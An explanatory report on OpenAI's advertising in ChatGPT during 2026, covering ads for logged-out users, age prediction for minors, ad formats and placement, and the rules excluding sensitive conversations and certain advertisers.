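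OpenAI had not announced the change and declined to comment when AdExchanger asked. Its help pages were contradictory at the time. One passage described the ads for logged-out users as "appropriate for all ages", while another said logged-out users would not see ads during the first phase of testing. OpenAI had apparently added the new rule without removing the old one.

One user's report is weak evidence of a policy change, but Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* confirmed the change within weeks. The May article reported that advertisers in the United States could reach logged-out users as well as logged-in ones, and that OpenAI's advertising options were less advanced in other countries. OpenAI's October help article treats logged-out ads as an established part of the service but doesn't specify the countries where they run.

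Advertisers had a reason to welcome the change, because showing ads to visitors without accounts creates more ad space. According to AdExchanger, several companies in the pilot were struggling to spend the money they had committed because ChatGPT was not showing enough ads. OpenAI had already cut the minimum commitment from $200,000 to $50,000, which makes it easier for an advertiser to use up its budget but doesn't increase the number of ads ChatGPT can show.

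The Keyword concluded that OpenAI can match ads to these visitors only by what they are asking at that moment, since it has no history for them. This is mostly right, but the help article says OpenAI also uses basic context such as general location and language, which a website can usually estimate without an account.

The change does not break any of OpenAI's lasting promises, since the login requirement applied only to the test. But users had little chance to learn of the new rule. Plus subscribers who open ChatGPT without logging in could also see ads that their subscription would otherwise remove, because OpenAI presumably cannot tell them from other anonymous visitors.

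### A stated age and a predicted age

In the launch post, OpenAI promised not to show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. A user who gives their age as 15 will therefore see no ads, even if everything else about the account suggests an adult, and neither will a user who gives their age as 30 if OpenAI's system predicts that they are under 18.

The first test relies on honesty. It excludes teenagers who give their real age and misses those who don't. OpenAI uses age prediction to catch the second group. In the October help article, OpenAI lists five kinds of signals that its model considers:

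- the age the user has stated
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the person typically uses it
- patterns of use over time
- the general topics the person discusses

The model combines these signals to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI doesn't explain how much each one counts. Even combined, the signals could be ambiguous, because a math teacher preparing lessons in the evening could use ChatGPT in much the same way as a teenager who mostly asks about algebra homework after school and on weekends.

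Two of the signals have obvious weaknesses. Stated age is both an input to the age prediction and a separate test, so a teenager who enters a false birth date passes that test and may also skew the prediction. Account history is missing when an account is new, so in the first days of use the model has little data beyond what the user has claimed and the first few topics they have raised.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, a few weeks before the ads, mainly to apply stricter content rules to teenagers. It said it would use the stricter settings when it was not confident about someone's age. Adults placed in them by mistake could confirm their age by taking a selfie, which Persona, an outside identity-checking company, would assess.

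The help article doesn't make clear whether the cautious fallback also applies to ads. In the launch post, OpenAI excluded accounts that it *predicts* belong to minors, and an account whose age is uncertain has not, strictly speaking, been predicted to belong to one. If OpenAI treats every uncertain account as a minor's, none of them are shown ads. If it withholds ads only when it predicts that the user is a minor, an uncertain account with an adult's stated age can still be shown them.

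OpenAI now writes that it identifies minors through account-level age information and "age prediction where available", a qualification that was missing in February. Where prediction is not available, a false birth date is enough to make a teenager's account eligible for ads. The help article does not list the places or accounts without age prediction, which matters more now that ads run in dozens of countries instead of one.

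### When age prediction is wrong

If the system misclassifies a minor as an adult, the minor sees ads, and OpenAI may choose them using past chats as well as the current one. The minor may also see ads with mature content. In the October help article, OpenAI limits these to "eligible logged-in users", and a 16-year-old classified as an adult could well qualify.

An adult mistaken for a minor sees no ads, so OpenAI loses revenue, but the user has no reason to complain about the missing ads. The account also gets stricter content settings, which are the most likely reason for an adult to go through an age check. Once the check succeeds, the account becomes eligible for ads again.

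Unless OpenAI improves its age-prediction model, it can show ads to fewer minors only by wrongly withholding them from more adults, and vice versa. Suppose that 1,000 Free users have all given an adult age, but 50 are really minors. A system that identifies 80 percent of the minors and mistakes 4 percent of the adults for minors would show ads to 10 minors and withhold them from 38 adults. If OpenAI set the system to classify more users as minors, it might identify 90 percent of the minors but mistake 10 percent of the adults for minors. It would then show ads to 5 minors and withhold them from 95 adults.

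In this example, keeping ads from 5 more minors means also withholding them from 57 adults. OpenAI decides how strict the system is. It has a financial reason to make it less strict, but its promise to parents and the damage to its reputation if teenagers saw unsuitable ads are reasons to make it stricter.

The help article gives no error rate for either mistake. A single accuracy figure would not be very informative, because in the example a system that classified everyone as an adult would be right 95 percent of the time and identify no minors. A useful report would give the share of minors the system misses and the share of adults it mistakes for minors, ideally by country and separately for new accounts.

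Even OpenAI would need some effort to produce these numbers, because it would have to compare the predictions with users' real ages and couldn't rely on the ages users state, which the system is meant to check. Adults who verify their age are a poor sample, since most do so only after the system has made a mistake. Outside researchers could create accounts that imitate teenagers' behavior and record whether ads appear. This could reveal clear failures, but the results would depend on how realistic the imitation was.

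### Minors who are not logged in

When a visitor is logged out, OpenAI has almost nothing to base an age check on, because it has no stated age, account history or pattern of use over months. It could still try to guess the visitor's age from the topic of the conversation and the time of day, but it describes age prediction only for accounts.

OpenAI restricts which ads logged-out visitors can see, and the October help article describes these ads as "appropriate for all audiences". OpenAI tries to keep minors with accounts from seeing any ads, but it accepts that logged-out minors may see them and tries to make sure the content is suitable.

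In February, OpenAI promised to keep ads out of minors' accounts, and only logged-in users could see ads. OpenAI has since dropped the login requirement, which does not break the wording of the promise because it covered only accounts. A 15-year-old who has given their true age still sees no ads while logged in, but may now see them after logging out.

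## What an ad looked like and where it appeared

In February 2026, an ad in ChatGPT was a small card below an answer, with a picture, a headline and a line or two of text. Over the following months, OpenAI adjusted the card's width and added more pictures. Ads stayed below the answers until the autumn, when OpenAI began showing some of them while ChatGPT was creating an image.

### The parts of an ad

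OpenAI illustrated its launch post with an invented example. A listing from "Heirloom Groceries" for an enchilada kit, with its price and cooking time, appears below ChatGPT's tips for planning a potluck. The example also includes a short note to assure the user that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that chats stay private.

The real ads had a similar layout, with these parts:

- a "Sponsored" label
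- the advertiser's name and logo, the logo being a *favicon*, the small icon that a browser shows on a website's tab
- a headline
- a short description
- an image
- a link to the advertiser's landing page
- a button with three dots, which opens a menu for hiding or reporting the ad, among other things

OpenAI's November guide for advertisers lists all of these except the label and the menu, which OpenAI presumably adds itself. Both were there from the start. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads trial*, an early report from a company that monitors search ads for advertisers, describes a clear "Sponsored" label and a three-dot menu on each card.

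The card had little room for text. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT Ads are beginning to appear for more users* (2026) quotes two Expedia ads from February, both cut off before the end. One advertised "Last Minute Weekend Getaways" and then repeated "Last Minute". The other advertised "Romantic Trips for Couples" and also repeated its wording. Shopifreaks' editor suspected from their style alone that ChatGPT had written them.

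OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recommends short headlines within the character limits, and descriptions that add information instead of repeating the headline. Expedia would have benefited from this advice, but OpenAI published it later.

OpenAI changed the card only slightly in the first months. Digiday reported that OpenAI had narrowed it from 480 to 440 pixels while looking for a balance of text and image that would not distract people from the chat. Digiday had also seen mock-ups with a larger image and an optional button. The button could read "shop now", "book now", "sign up" or "learn more", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*.

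When a reporter put 500 questions to the mobile app for Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, every ad already had a button linking to a website. The mock-ups seem to have let advertisers choose the button's text.

### Below the answer, never inside it

The help article's rule on position was more exact than the launch post's. VPNCentral's *OpenAI’s public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*, written before the first expansion abroad, gives the position as "below the end of a response". Tech Tactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out* describes the ad as a separate unit outside the text of the answer.

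Under this rule, OpenAI could not put an ad between two paragraphs of a long answer or next to one item in a list of hotels. The user would get the whole answer first and could stop reading before reaching the ad.

Adthena found that the ad cards appeared in the flow of the chat, not in a sidebar. If the user asked a follow-up question, the next answer would come below the ad, leaving it between the two answers.

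*ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that one of OpenAI's January mock-ups had an ad in a different position, at the top of a conversation in the mobile app. This was probably the second Santa Fe screen, in which a user has opened a separate chat to ask about a cottage listing. If so, it was an early picture of an ad that users can ask questions about, not an alternative position for ordinary ads.

Early observers found ads where the help article said they would be. When Adthena asked ChatGPT, "What's the best way to book a weekend away?", an Expedia ad appeared under the first answer. Ashley Fletcher of Adthena noted that this contradicted predictions that ads would appear only after some back-and-forth.

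Adthena tried more than 1,500 prompts and saw most ads after the first prompt, though some appeared only when it asked the same question a third or fourth time. Wired's reporter also got ads after the opening question of new conversations. A single sentence could therefore trigger an ad, at least when it concerned something an advertiser wanted to sell.

Ads appeared on both phones and computers. AdGuard's *ChatGPT ads hit the Web* describes them in the web version and in a public test version of the Android app. It also describes full-screen pages that introduced users to the ads and their settings. The description relies on screenshots that Tibor Blaho posted on X, so it is not independent evidence, but Wired's test confirms that ads ran in the mobile app.

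AdGuard, which sells ad-blocking software, also pointed out that because the ad is outside ChatGPT's reply, a good ad blocker should have no trouble removing it from the web version. An ad written into the answer would be much harder to remove, since the blocker would have to work out which sentences someone had paid for.

The largest check on the placement rule comes from SE Ranking, which makes search marketing tools. It analyzed more than 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 subject areas and found every ad below the response, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. About 26 percent of the prompts, or roughly 13,000, produced ads. This is strong evidence that the rule holds for ordinary shopping questions, but much weaker evidence for image requests, which the commercial prompts probably didn't include.

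### Was there only one ad at a time?

*Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide the consultancy Generation Digital wrote when the test was still limited to the United States, gives the limit as "one ad unit at a time" when relevant to the conversation. The guide is the best evidence for how OpenAI worded the one-ad rule in February.

The one-ad limit probably came from OpenAI's help page, because the same paragraph in Generation Digital's guide lists four places without ads, and VPNCentral found that list on the help page. Generation Digital was paraphrasing, so OpenAI's wording may have been slightly different.

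Two weeks into the test, Shopifreaks reported two Expedia ads side by side under one answer. Adthena also saw two ads for Best Buy, the electronics retailer, under one answer about iPhones. The reports are not fully independent, since Shopifreaks credits the Expedia sighting to Fletcher, but they involve different advertisers and questions, which makes a single glitch less likely.

Whether these pairs broke the rule depends on what OpenAI counts as one ad unit. In the October help article, OpenAI writes that users will see one unit below a response and that it "may contain one or multiple images". Both cards in each February pair came from the same advertiser, so OpenAI could have counted them as one unit if they shared a "Sponsored" label.

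Most people would call the two Expedia cards separate ads, because each had its own headline and description, and one offered last-minute weekends while the other offered romantic trips. If the rule allows one advertiser at a time, both pairs comply, but if it allows one offer at a time, Expedia's pair breaks it.

OpenAI's explanation of how it orders ads doesn't make clear whether more than one ad could appear under the same answer. The company wrote in the launch post that if several advertisers were available, it would choose the most relevant one "to show you first". The word "first" allows for a second ad, but that ad could appear under a later answer instead of beside the first one.

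SE Ranking's results fit the stricter reading of the rule. Each ad in its sample contained a single sponsored offer, with no competing advertiser next to it. Pairs like Expedia's were therefore either an early experiment that OpenAI had ended by then or too rare to appear among about 13,000 ads. Two rival advertisers under the same answer would break the rule on any reading, but no one has reported such a case.

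An ad can include several images. According to OpenAI, advertisers who choose this format upload four to six square pictures. The pictures appear under one headline and description, and clicking any of them opens the same web page. A furniture shop could show a sofa from five angles, or five different sofas, but it could not link each picture to a different product page. The only button for these ads is "Learn more".

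### Four places without ads

Early in the test, OpenAI kept ads out of four places, even for eligible users. VPNCentral, Tech Tactician and Generation Digital all give the same list, which the table compares with the October help article.

| Place | Early in the test | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory | No ads | No ads |
| ChatGPT without logging in | No ads | Ads since April |
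| After image generation | No ads | Ads while ChatGPT generates the image; no stated rule for afterward |
| Atlas, OpenAI's web browser | No ads | No stated rule |

Only the rule against ads in Temporary Chats is clearly unchanged. There seems to be no technical reason for it, since OpenAI could match an ad to the current question without using memory. The rule is more likely a concession to people who choose these chats for privacy.

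StackAdapt's *Everything you need to know about advertising on ChatGPT right now*, a guide from a company that helps businesses buy ads, covers the mid-April expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand but still lists all four exclusions. The exclusion for logged-out users was out of date by then or very soon after.

According to VPNCentral, OpenAI promised on its help page to provide updates if any of the exclusions changed. It announced the ads during image generation weeks before users reported seeing them, but it showed ads to logged-out users without announcing them.

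Atlas is the most uncertain case. The October help article no longer mentions the browser, which it previously excluded from ads. OpenAI may have started showing ads there, or it may have just deleted the sentence while rewriting the page. Free-plan users can therefore no longer rely on Atlas being ad-free.

### An ad while the user waits

OpenAI introduced a "new visual ad format" on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The accompanying picture shows two phone screens with grocery ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Each ad has product images and a "Learn more" button. OpenAI planned to start testing the format in the United States later that month with a small group of advertisers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

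By 10 November the ads had reached users. Barry Schwartz, who runs a news site about search engines, got one when he asked ChatGPT for an image. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* that the ad had the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappeared when the image was ready.

OpenAI describes the same sequence in its help article:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for an image.
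2. While ChatGPT works on it, an ad may appear with several images from one advertiser.
3. The user can select the ad to open the advertiser's link, or wait.
4. The ad disappears when the requested image is finished.

This is the only format that clearly departs from "below the response", because the user sees the ad before the response is finished. Someone reading an answer can ignore the ad beneath it, but someone waiting for a picture has nothing else to look at, which probably makes this position more valuable to advertisers.

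The old exclusion applied to the time *after* image generation, so an ad that disappears when the image arrives doesn't contradict its wording. A product photo directly under a picture that ChatGPT has just made could look like part of the result. The new format may avoid this problem, because the ad and the finished picture are never on the screen together.

OpenAI's lasting promises allow the change because they cover an ad's label and its separation from the answer, but not its position. *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, which OpenAI published on 31 August, repeats that ads are "always clearly labeled and separate". An ad in its own box under the words "Here's an ad" is consistent with that.

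The January plan also called for ads to appear when a product or service was relevant to the current conversation. Juozas Kaziukėnas, who alerted Schwartz to the new format, wrote that his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food", apparently the subject of the ad he saw. One ad can't show how common such mismatches are. But many requests for images, such as a birthday card or a portrait of a robot, give less indication of what a user might buy than a question about which phone to buy.

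OpenAI has not updated all its documents to reflect the change. Its November guide for advertisers still includes the line "Ads appear below ChatGPT responses", with no exception for images. The current rule on placement is in the help article for users.

### Changes to ads below the answer

Other new formats changed what an ad contains or how much space it takes up, but not its position.

The most noticeable change is the product carousel, a row of products that users can browse. Modern Retail (2026) reported in August that it appears in the same place as an ad for a single product. Three months earlier, OpenAI had begun letting retailers create ads in bulk from their product catalogs instead of building each one by hand. Digiday had described an OpenAI shopping format with prices and customer reviews, in which three or four upright cards could appear side by side.

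A carousel is harder to reconcile with the one-ad rule than an ad with several images. Modern Retail compares it to Google's shopping listings, where products from competing shops often appear together. If all the products in a ChatGPT carousel come from one retailer, OpenAI can still count it as one unit from one advertiser. But four products with four prices will look a lot like four ads to a user, just as Expedia's two trips looked like two ads in February.

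OpenAI opened the multi-image format to all advertisers as a public test on 26 October. The images can appear below an ordinary answer as well as during image generation, so using several images does not by itself change where an ad appears.

OpenAI also made the standard card wider that month. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that OpenAI had emailed advertisers to say the new version would use more of the conversation's width on desktop computers. OpenAI applied the new shape to existing ads, so advertisers didn't need to do anything. It had earlier made the card 40 pixels narrower. Users now see more advertising on the screen after an answer, even when the number of ads is the same.

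### Ads that users can message

OpenAI began testing a working version of the Santa Fe mock-up eight months after publishing it. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which answer users' questions on behalf of a business, on 16 September.

A user who sees a relevant ad can open a labeled conversation with the agent, describe what they need, ask follow-up questions and eventually follow a link to the business's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the format in the United States with selected advertisers and kept the agent's conversation separate from the one where the ad appeared.

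Sponsored Agents depart only partly from the placement rule. The ad that leads to the agent can still appear below an answer, and users choose whether to enter the sponsored conversation. Inside that conversation, the replies themselves are part of the advertising, whereas an ordinary ad is a small box next to ChatGPT's answer with room for a headline and a sentence or two. The agent can keep answering objections for as long as the user raises them.

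A user can also discuss an ad without talking to the business's agent, by sharing it with ChatGPT from the three-dot menu and asking about it in the normal chat. OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on the replies there. Someone considering the Santa Fe cottages could ask the sponsored agent whether they are quiet, then ask ChatGPT whether they are good value. Both replies would appear as chat text in the same app, so the label on the agent's conversation has to make clear which one a business is paying for.

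## Conversations and advertisers that were ruled out

OpenAI limits ads in ChatGPT with two separate rules. Under the placement rule, some conversations can't carry ads from any advertiser. The eligibility rule bars some businesses and products from advertising in any conversation. For example, a furniture shop can advertise in ChatGPT, but not to someone describing a bereavement, while a betting site can't advertise at all.

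The February launch post was vague about eligibility. OpenAI wrote only that it would be "deliberate about who we allow into the advertiser program" and would build protections against scams and misleading ads.

### What the February sentence left open

At launch, the placement rule barred ads from appearing "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". This wording doesn't specify how far ads had to be from such topics or which other topics were covered.

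In the February wording, "near" could refer to a single answer or to a whole conversation. For example, a user might describe panic attacks, get some advice, and ten minutes later ask in the same chat for a good pair of headphones. An ad under the headphone answer would be several screens away from the sensitive messages but still in the same conversation.

It is even harder to tell how the rule applies to a new chat the next day. With ad personalization on, OpenAI could use past chats to choose an ad, and the sentence limited where ads appeared, not what OpenAI could learn from a conversation. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had written to Sam Altman about this on 22 January. According to his office's *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement* (2026), he asked how OpenAI would keep ads out of sensitive conversations and, separately, whether it would process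 information from those conversations for advertising. In the October help article, OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information about users, but it doesn't say whether its own system disregards sensitive chats when it picks an ad for a later one.

"Like" introduces examples, so the list was open-ended. Divorce, religion and debt are sensitive topics for many people, and "regulated" could cover anything from banking to air travel. AdExchanger thought the rule could cover queries about giving advice to others and about making decisions and solving problems, which made up 9.2 percent and 8.5 percent of queries in OpenAI's own research from 2025. Most of these queries are probably harmless, but the figures give an idea of how many conversations the rule neither clearly allowed nor clearly excluded.

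Phillip Thune, the chief executive of Adthena, told AdExchanger that advertisers had received "no assurances" about where their ads would appear beyond the basic promise. He said nobody wants to appear next to a "really terrible prompt".

### Two lists of conversations without ads

The ad policies now contain two lists, which OpenAI calls brand-unsafe contexts and sensitive user contexts.

| | Brand-unsafe contexts | Sensitive user contexts |
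|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To spare advertisers from appearing beside unsuitable content | To spare users from ads that would feel intrusive |
| Crime and harm | Child abuse, terrorism, fraud, hacking, weapons, illegal goods, suicide and self-harm | |
| Offensive content | Sexual content, graphic violence, hate, profanity | |
| Public controversy | Political advocacy, contentious social issues, misinformation, wars and disasters | |
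| Vices | Gambling, smoking, vaping, alcohol use | |
| Personal matters | Exposing or stalking someone | Sensitive health conditions, serious mental distress, grief, loneliness, relationship distress, housing instability, urgent legal trouble, serious financial hardship, emotional dependence on ChatGPT |

OpenAI needs both lists because advertisers' interests don't always protect users. A company selling sleep aids might want to reach someone who can't sleep because of grief, and the conversation wouldn't embarrass the brand. But a profane joke can put off an advertiser without hurting the person who asked for it.

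Suicide is on the brand-unsafe list, between disasters and terrorism, although a person in crisis is the clearest case of a vulnerable user. This makes no practical difference, since ads can't appear in conversations covered by either list.

OpenAI defines some excluded categories by subject and others by what the user wants to do. It excludes any discussion of gambling, so a question about poker odds should produce no ads. It also excludes requests to carry out phishing, but a user asking how to recognize a fraudulent email could presumably still see an ad.

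The sensitive user contexts depend heavily on adjectives that OpenAI does not define. The health condition has to be "sensitive", the financial hardship "serious" and the legal jeopardy "urgent". OpenAI also limits the health condition to the user, a family member or a close friend, so a question about a colleague's cancer might fall outside that category. However, the policy separately excludes conversations about any real person's vulnerability, and gives a serious health condition as an example.

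OpenAI says its safeguards take into account the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention doesn't necessarily rule out ads, and presenting a topic as education or fiction doesn't automatically make them acceptable. The policy now covers conversations rather than positions on the screen, which partly settles the meaning of "near". But it doesn't specify how long a disclosure counts. Both OpenAI and the user who moves on from panic attacks to headphones could argue that the panic attacks are no longer central.

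On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI describes the safeguards as "designed to prevent" ads in these contexts. That is more cautious than its help article for users, which gives a plain "No" to the question of whether ads will appear in sensitive chats. On the advertiser page, OpenAI also offers qualifying advertisers a tool called Negative Phrases for narrow, brand-specific placement requirements. In October, OpenAI said it was developing new ways to understand brand suitability.

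### Products that nobody can advertise

The eligibility rule started narrow. OpenAI concentrated on household goods, local services, travel and entertainment, digital products and education, and it still describes these as its main categories. Its list of disallowed ads includes:

- dating apps, sexual services and adult companion apps
- alcoholic drinks above 0.5 percent alcohol, tobacco and vaping products
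- betting, lotteries and casinos
- cannabis, psychedelics and related equipment
- counterfeit goods
- diet pills, detox programs and health coaching
- individual job openings and homes for sale or rent
- political ads and all ads from government bodies

Several of the bans have exceptions for ads that only touch on the subject. A casino resort can advertise hotel rooms if gambling is not the focus, and a job site can advertise itself as long as neither the ad nor the landing page mentions a specific job opening.

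The political ban covers candidates, parties, referendums, legislation, contested social issues and ads that encourage people to vote, even if they favor no one. It also covers government public service announcements, so a city health department can't advertise a free flu clinic. OpenAI doesn't explain why it included governments. One advantage is that OpenAI never has to decide whether an official message is neutral information or propaganda, which would become more awkward as ads spread to dozens of countries.

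The ban applies to the content of the ad, so it doesn't stop a newspaper from selling subscriptions. SE Ranking measured ads on commercial prompts in its News & Politics category. Many of the prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) concluded that these were ordinary commercial ads, not political ones.

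Since September, OpenAI has stated that it can decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. It could therefore refuse an ad from the maker of a rival chatbot, even if the product is permitted and the ad meets every content rule.

### Health and finance, with approval

OpenAI admits some health and financial advertisers in the United States case by case, and may ask them for proof of a license.

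| | Categories OpenAI may approve | Categories it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Health insurance, dental and vision services, hospitals and urgent care, medical tests, consumer medical devices, dietary supplements, minor cosmetic procedures, disease awareness campaigns | Experimental therapies, high-risk procedures, unsupported treatment claims, products that prey on body image or distress |
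| Finance | Bank accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages, car and personal loans, payments, investing, financial planning, credit monitoring | Credit repair, debt settlement, debt assistance, alternative investments such as bullion |

Outside the US, OpenAI generally prohibits health ads, and it prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them.

Most of the financial products OpenAI refuses to advertise are for people already in trouble with debt. It may still approve ads for personal loans, which also appeal to people short of money. The main protection for those users is therefore the placement rule, which bars lenders' ads from appearing beside conversations about serious financial hardship.

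Prescription drugs are not among the listed health categories. In June, Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not yet accept ads from pharmaceutical brands and that the advertising agency Havas had been "pushing" it to do so. Amy Winger of the agency VML, however, described her clients in finance as "curious with a big dose of caution", partly because they worried about ChatGPT users making large financial decisions too quickly.

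Even approved advertisers can't show ads in every relevant conversation. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, an article from a marketing agency, gives the example of an approved health insurer whose ad can't appear while someone is describing symptoms. In search advertising, that person might be the insurer's ideal audience.

### The awkward case of legal services

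For much of the summer, OpenAI's policy on law firms contradicted itself. A general passage listed legal services, along with health and finance, among the categories in which OpenAI might approve advertisers. The detailed section prohibited ads for legal advice and representation, including immigration, personal injury, legal claims and document preparation. TechWyse and Search Engine Journal noticed the conflict, and TechWyse advised advertisers to follow the detailed section.

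Later in August, OpenAI reversed the detailed rule for the US. Licensed professionals there can now advertise legal services, including the four that the rule had listed as examples of prohibited services. The prohibition remains in place outside the US.

The general passage still doesn't quite match the detailed section on legal ads. In the general passage, OpenAI allows these ads "on a limited basis" and only with its prior approval, while in the detailed section it permits them for licensed professionals and says it may ask for proof of a license. A law firm can't tell from the text whether it needs approval before it starts advertising.

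OpenAI lists immigration services among the legal ads it permits, but another section of its rules prohibits ads that "meaningfully" refer to sensitive social issues and gives immigration as an example. The sensible reading is that an immigration lawyer can offer help with a visa application but can't mention the border debate, though OpenAI has not written this down.

The placement rule also keeps lawyers' ads from reaching many of the people most likely to hire them. Someone who has just been arrested is in urgent legal jeopardy, so no ad, even a defense lawyer's, should appear in a conversation about the arrest.

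### Eight versions in nine months

The exact dates in the table come from TechWyse for July, Search Engine Journal for the first August revision and the top of the policies for November.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change | Rule affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March | First publication | Both |
| 1.1 | April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default | Placement |
| 1.2 | May | New section on how OpenAI reviews ads and enforces its standards | Both |
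| 1.3 | 15 July | New standards for advertisers; list of eligible health and financial categories and markets | Eligibility |
| 1.4 | 10 August | Clearer position on housing and job listings | Eligibility |
| 1.5 | Later in August | Legal services permitted in the US | Eligibility |
| 1.6 | September | Right to decline ads that conflict with OpenAI's principles, business interests or competitive position | Eligibility |
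| 1.7 | 20 November | Clarifications and more detail | Both |

The April revision matters most to users. Since then, conversations in which ChatGPT gives medical, legal or financial advice have been eligible for ads unless they are sensitive or belong to another excluded category. The later revisions mostly concern which advertisers can buy ads in these conversations.

Taya Christianson, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Marketing Brew that the company was not widely showing ads in these conversations but might do so in limited circumstances. Her examples were general questions about exercise or diet, and broad financial questions that might bring up an ad for a budgeting tool.

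### From "health" to "personal health"

The shift is visible in the wording of the three documents.

| Launch post, February | Help article, October | Ad policies, November |
|---|---|---|
| "health" | "personal health" | A sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend |
| "mental health" | "mental health" | "Significant" distress in a specific person |
| "politics" | "politics" | Political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilization |
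| "regulated topics" | Not in the list of sensitive topics | No general exclusion |
| No mention of personal hardship | No mention | Grief, loneliness, housing instability, serious financial hardship and others |

Under the February wording, a question about how much protein a runner needs was about health, so it should have had no ads. It is not about personal health as the current rule uses the term, so an ad for a shop selling protein bars could now appear beneath it.

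Marketing Brew compared the policies with a copy from 29 April and found that OpenAI had added personal health conversations to the sensitive contexts, which it described as a stronger restriction. The phrase is weaker than the wording in the launch post. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI had little need to protect personal health conversations separately while it still blocked medical advice in general. The changelog doesn't mention the addition, which OpenAI could have made in either the April or the May revision.

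The word "regulated" took longer to disappear. After the July revision, TechWyse still described the help article as keeping ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics". By October, the equivalent sentence mentioned only sensitive topics.

OpenAI had announced in its launch post that it would loosen the rule, saying it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". It has not published any measure of how mature the safeguards were by April.

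### Three messages under the old and new rules

| Message | February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did a pollster find about the race for governor? | No ads | The documents conflict |
| How do these two dental insurance plans compare? | Probably no ads | Eligible for ads |
| I keep having panic attacks at work. What should I do? | No ads | No ads |

The pollster question is about politics, which OpenAI excluded by name in February and still excludes in its help article. But the ad policies exclude advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilization, and asking for a poll result is none of these. If the poll was about abortion, the exclusion for contentious social issues might apply instead. OpenAI's published text leaves it unclear whether the question is excluded, and the answer depends on which document the company's software follows.

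Dental insurance is both a health topic and a regulated product, so the February rule probably excluded it, though a user comparing prices might have called it shopping. Under the current rule, a question about dental insurance should be eligible because it discloses no health condition. An ad from an approved American insurer or a toothpaste brand could appear under the answer. If the user adds that they have an abscess and can't afford treatment, it is unclear whether the abscess counts as a "sensitive" condition or the lack of money as "serious" hardship.

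Every version of the rule excludes ads beside the message about panic attacks, because it concerns the user's own mental health. The exclusion covers every advertiser, including a shop selling headphones. If a student asks what a panic attack is for a psychology essay, the case is harder to classify, because the help article excludes mental health without qualification, while the ad policies exclude it only when a specific person is in distress.

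### Can software recognize a sensitive conversation?

ChatGPT has too many conversations for staff to read, so software has to apply the placement rule. The NYU Stern Center doubted in January that a language model could reliably tell what counts as sensitive among billions of highly personal questions. AdExchanger considered the task harder than in web search because conversations with chatbots are often personal and subjective.

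People also don't always name their problem. A user who asks for a cheap motel that takes weekly payments and allows children might be planning a vacation or leaving a violent partner. A travel ad would be useful in the first case and possibly upsetting in the second.

Even a very good system would make many mistakes at ChatGPT's size. More than a million of its 800 million weekly users talk to it about problems such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, according to Gross and van Kolfschooten in *Advertising to the distressed*. If each had one such conversation a week and the system missed one in a hundred, it would wrongly treat more than 10,000 conversations a week as suitable for ads. Fewer would show ads, since some of these users have ad-free plans and many conversations have no matching advertiser.

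Gross and van Kolfschooten also worry about ads shown after a conversation ends. They describe someone who discusses insomnia or anxiety and later sees ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone who discusses body image and later sees ads for cosmetic procedures or weight-loss programs. OpenAI's ban on ads for diet pills and products that prey on body image would stop some of these. But OpenAI may approve ads for supplements and minor cosmetic procedures, and the placement rule doesn't clearly prevent an old conversation from influencing the ads in a new one.

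Their evidence that this happens in ChatGPT is weak, though they are more convincing that the published rules have a gap. They warn that chatbots could label users as "stress reactors" or "easily deflated", but they don't show that OpenAI keeps such profiles. The passage they quote from its privacy policy is about sharing data with service providers, not advertisers.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower rule. A ban on everything related to health also removes ads for running shoes and toothbrushes, which few people would find intrusive, and reduces the income that OpenAI says pays for free access. A ban based on topics can also overlook sensitive conversations. Grief and loneliness are not regulated topics and were not among OpenAI's three examples in February, though the current policy names both. An ad in a conversation about either could feel worse than one beside a question about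 vitamins.

The narrower rule is harder for software to apply, however. It is fairly easy to recognize that a conversation is about health, but much harder to recognize that a health question comes from a frightened person. Under the February rule, a system that mistook a worried patient for a curious reader would still have blocked the ad, because both were asking about health. Since April, the same mistake lets the ad through. OpenAI has not published how often its software misses a sensitive conversation.

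### No direct test so far

No published audit appears to have tested the sensitive-topic rule directly. The closest figure is from SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026), which found ads on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts, but these were commercial questions and the rate doesn't show a breach. Wired listed the ads its reporter saw after 500 questions but reported no results for sensitive questions.

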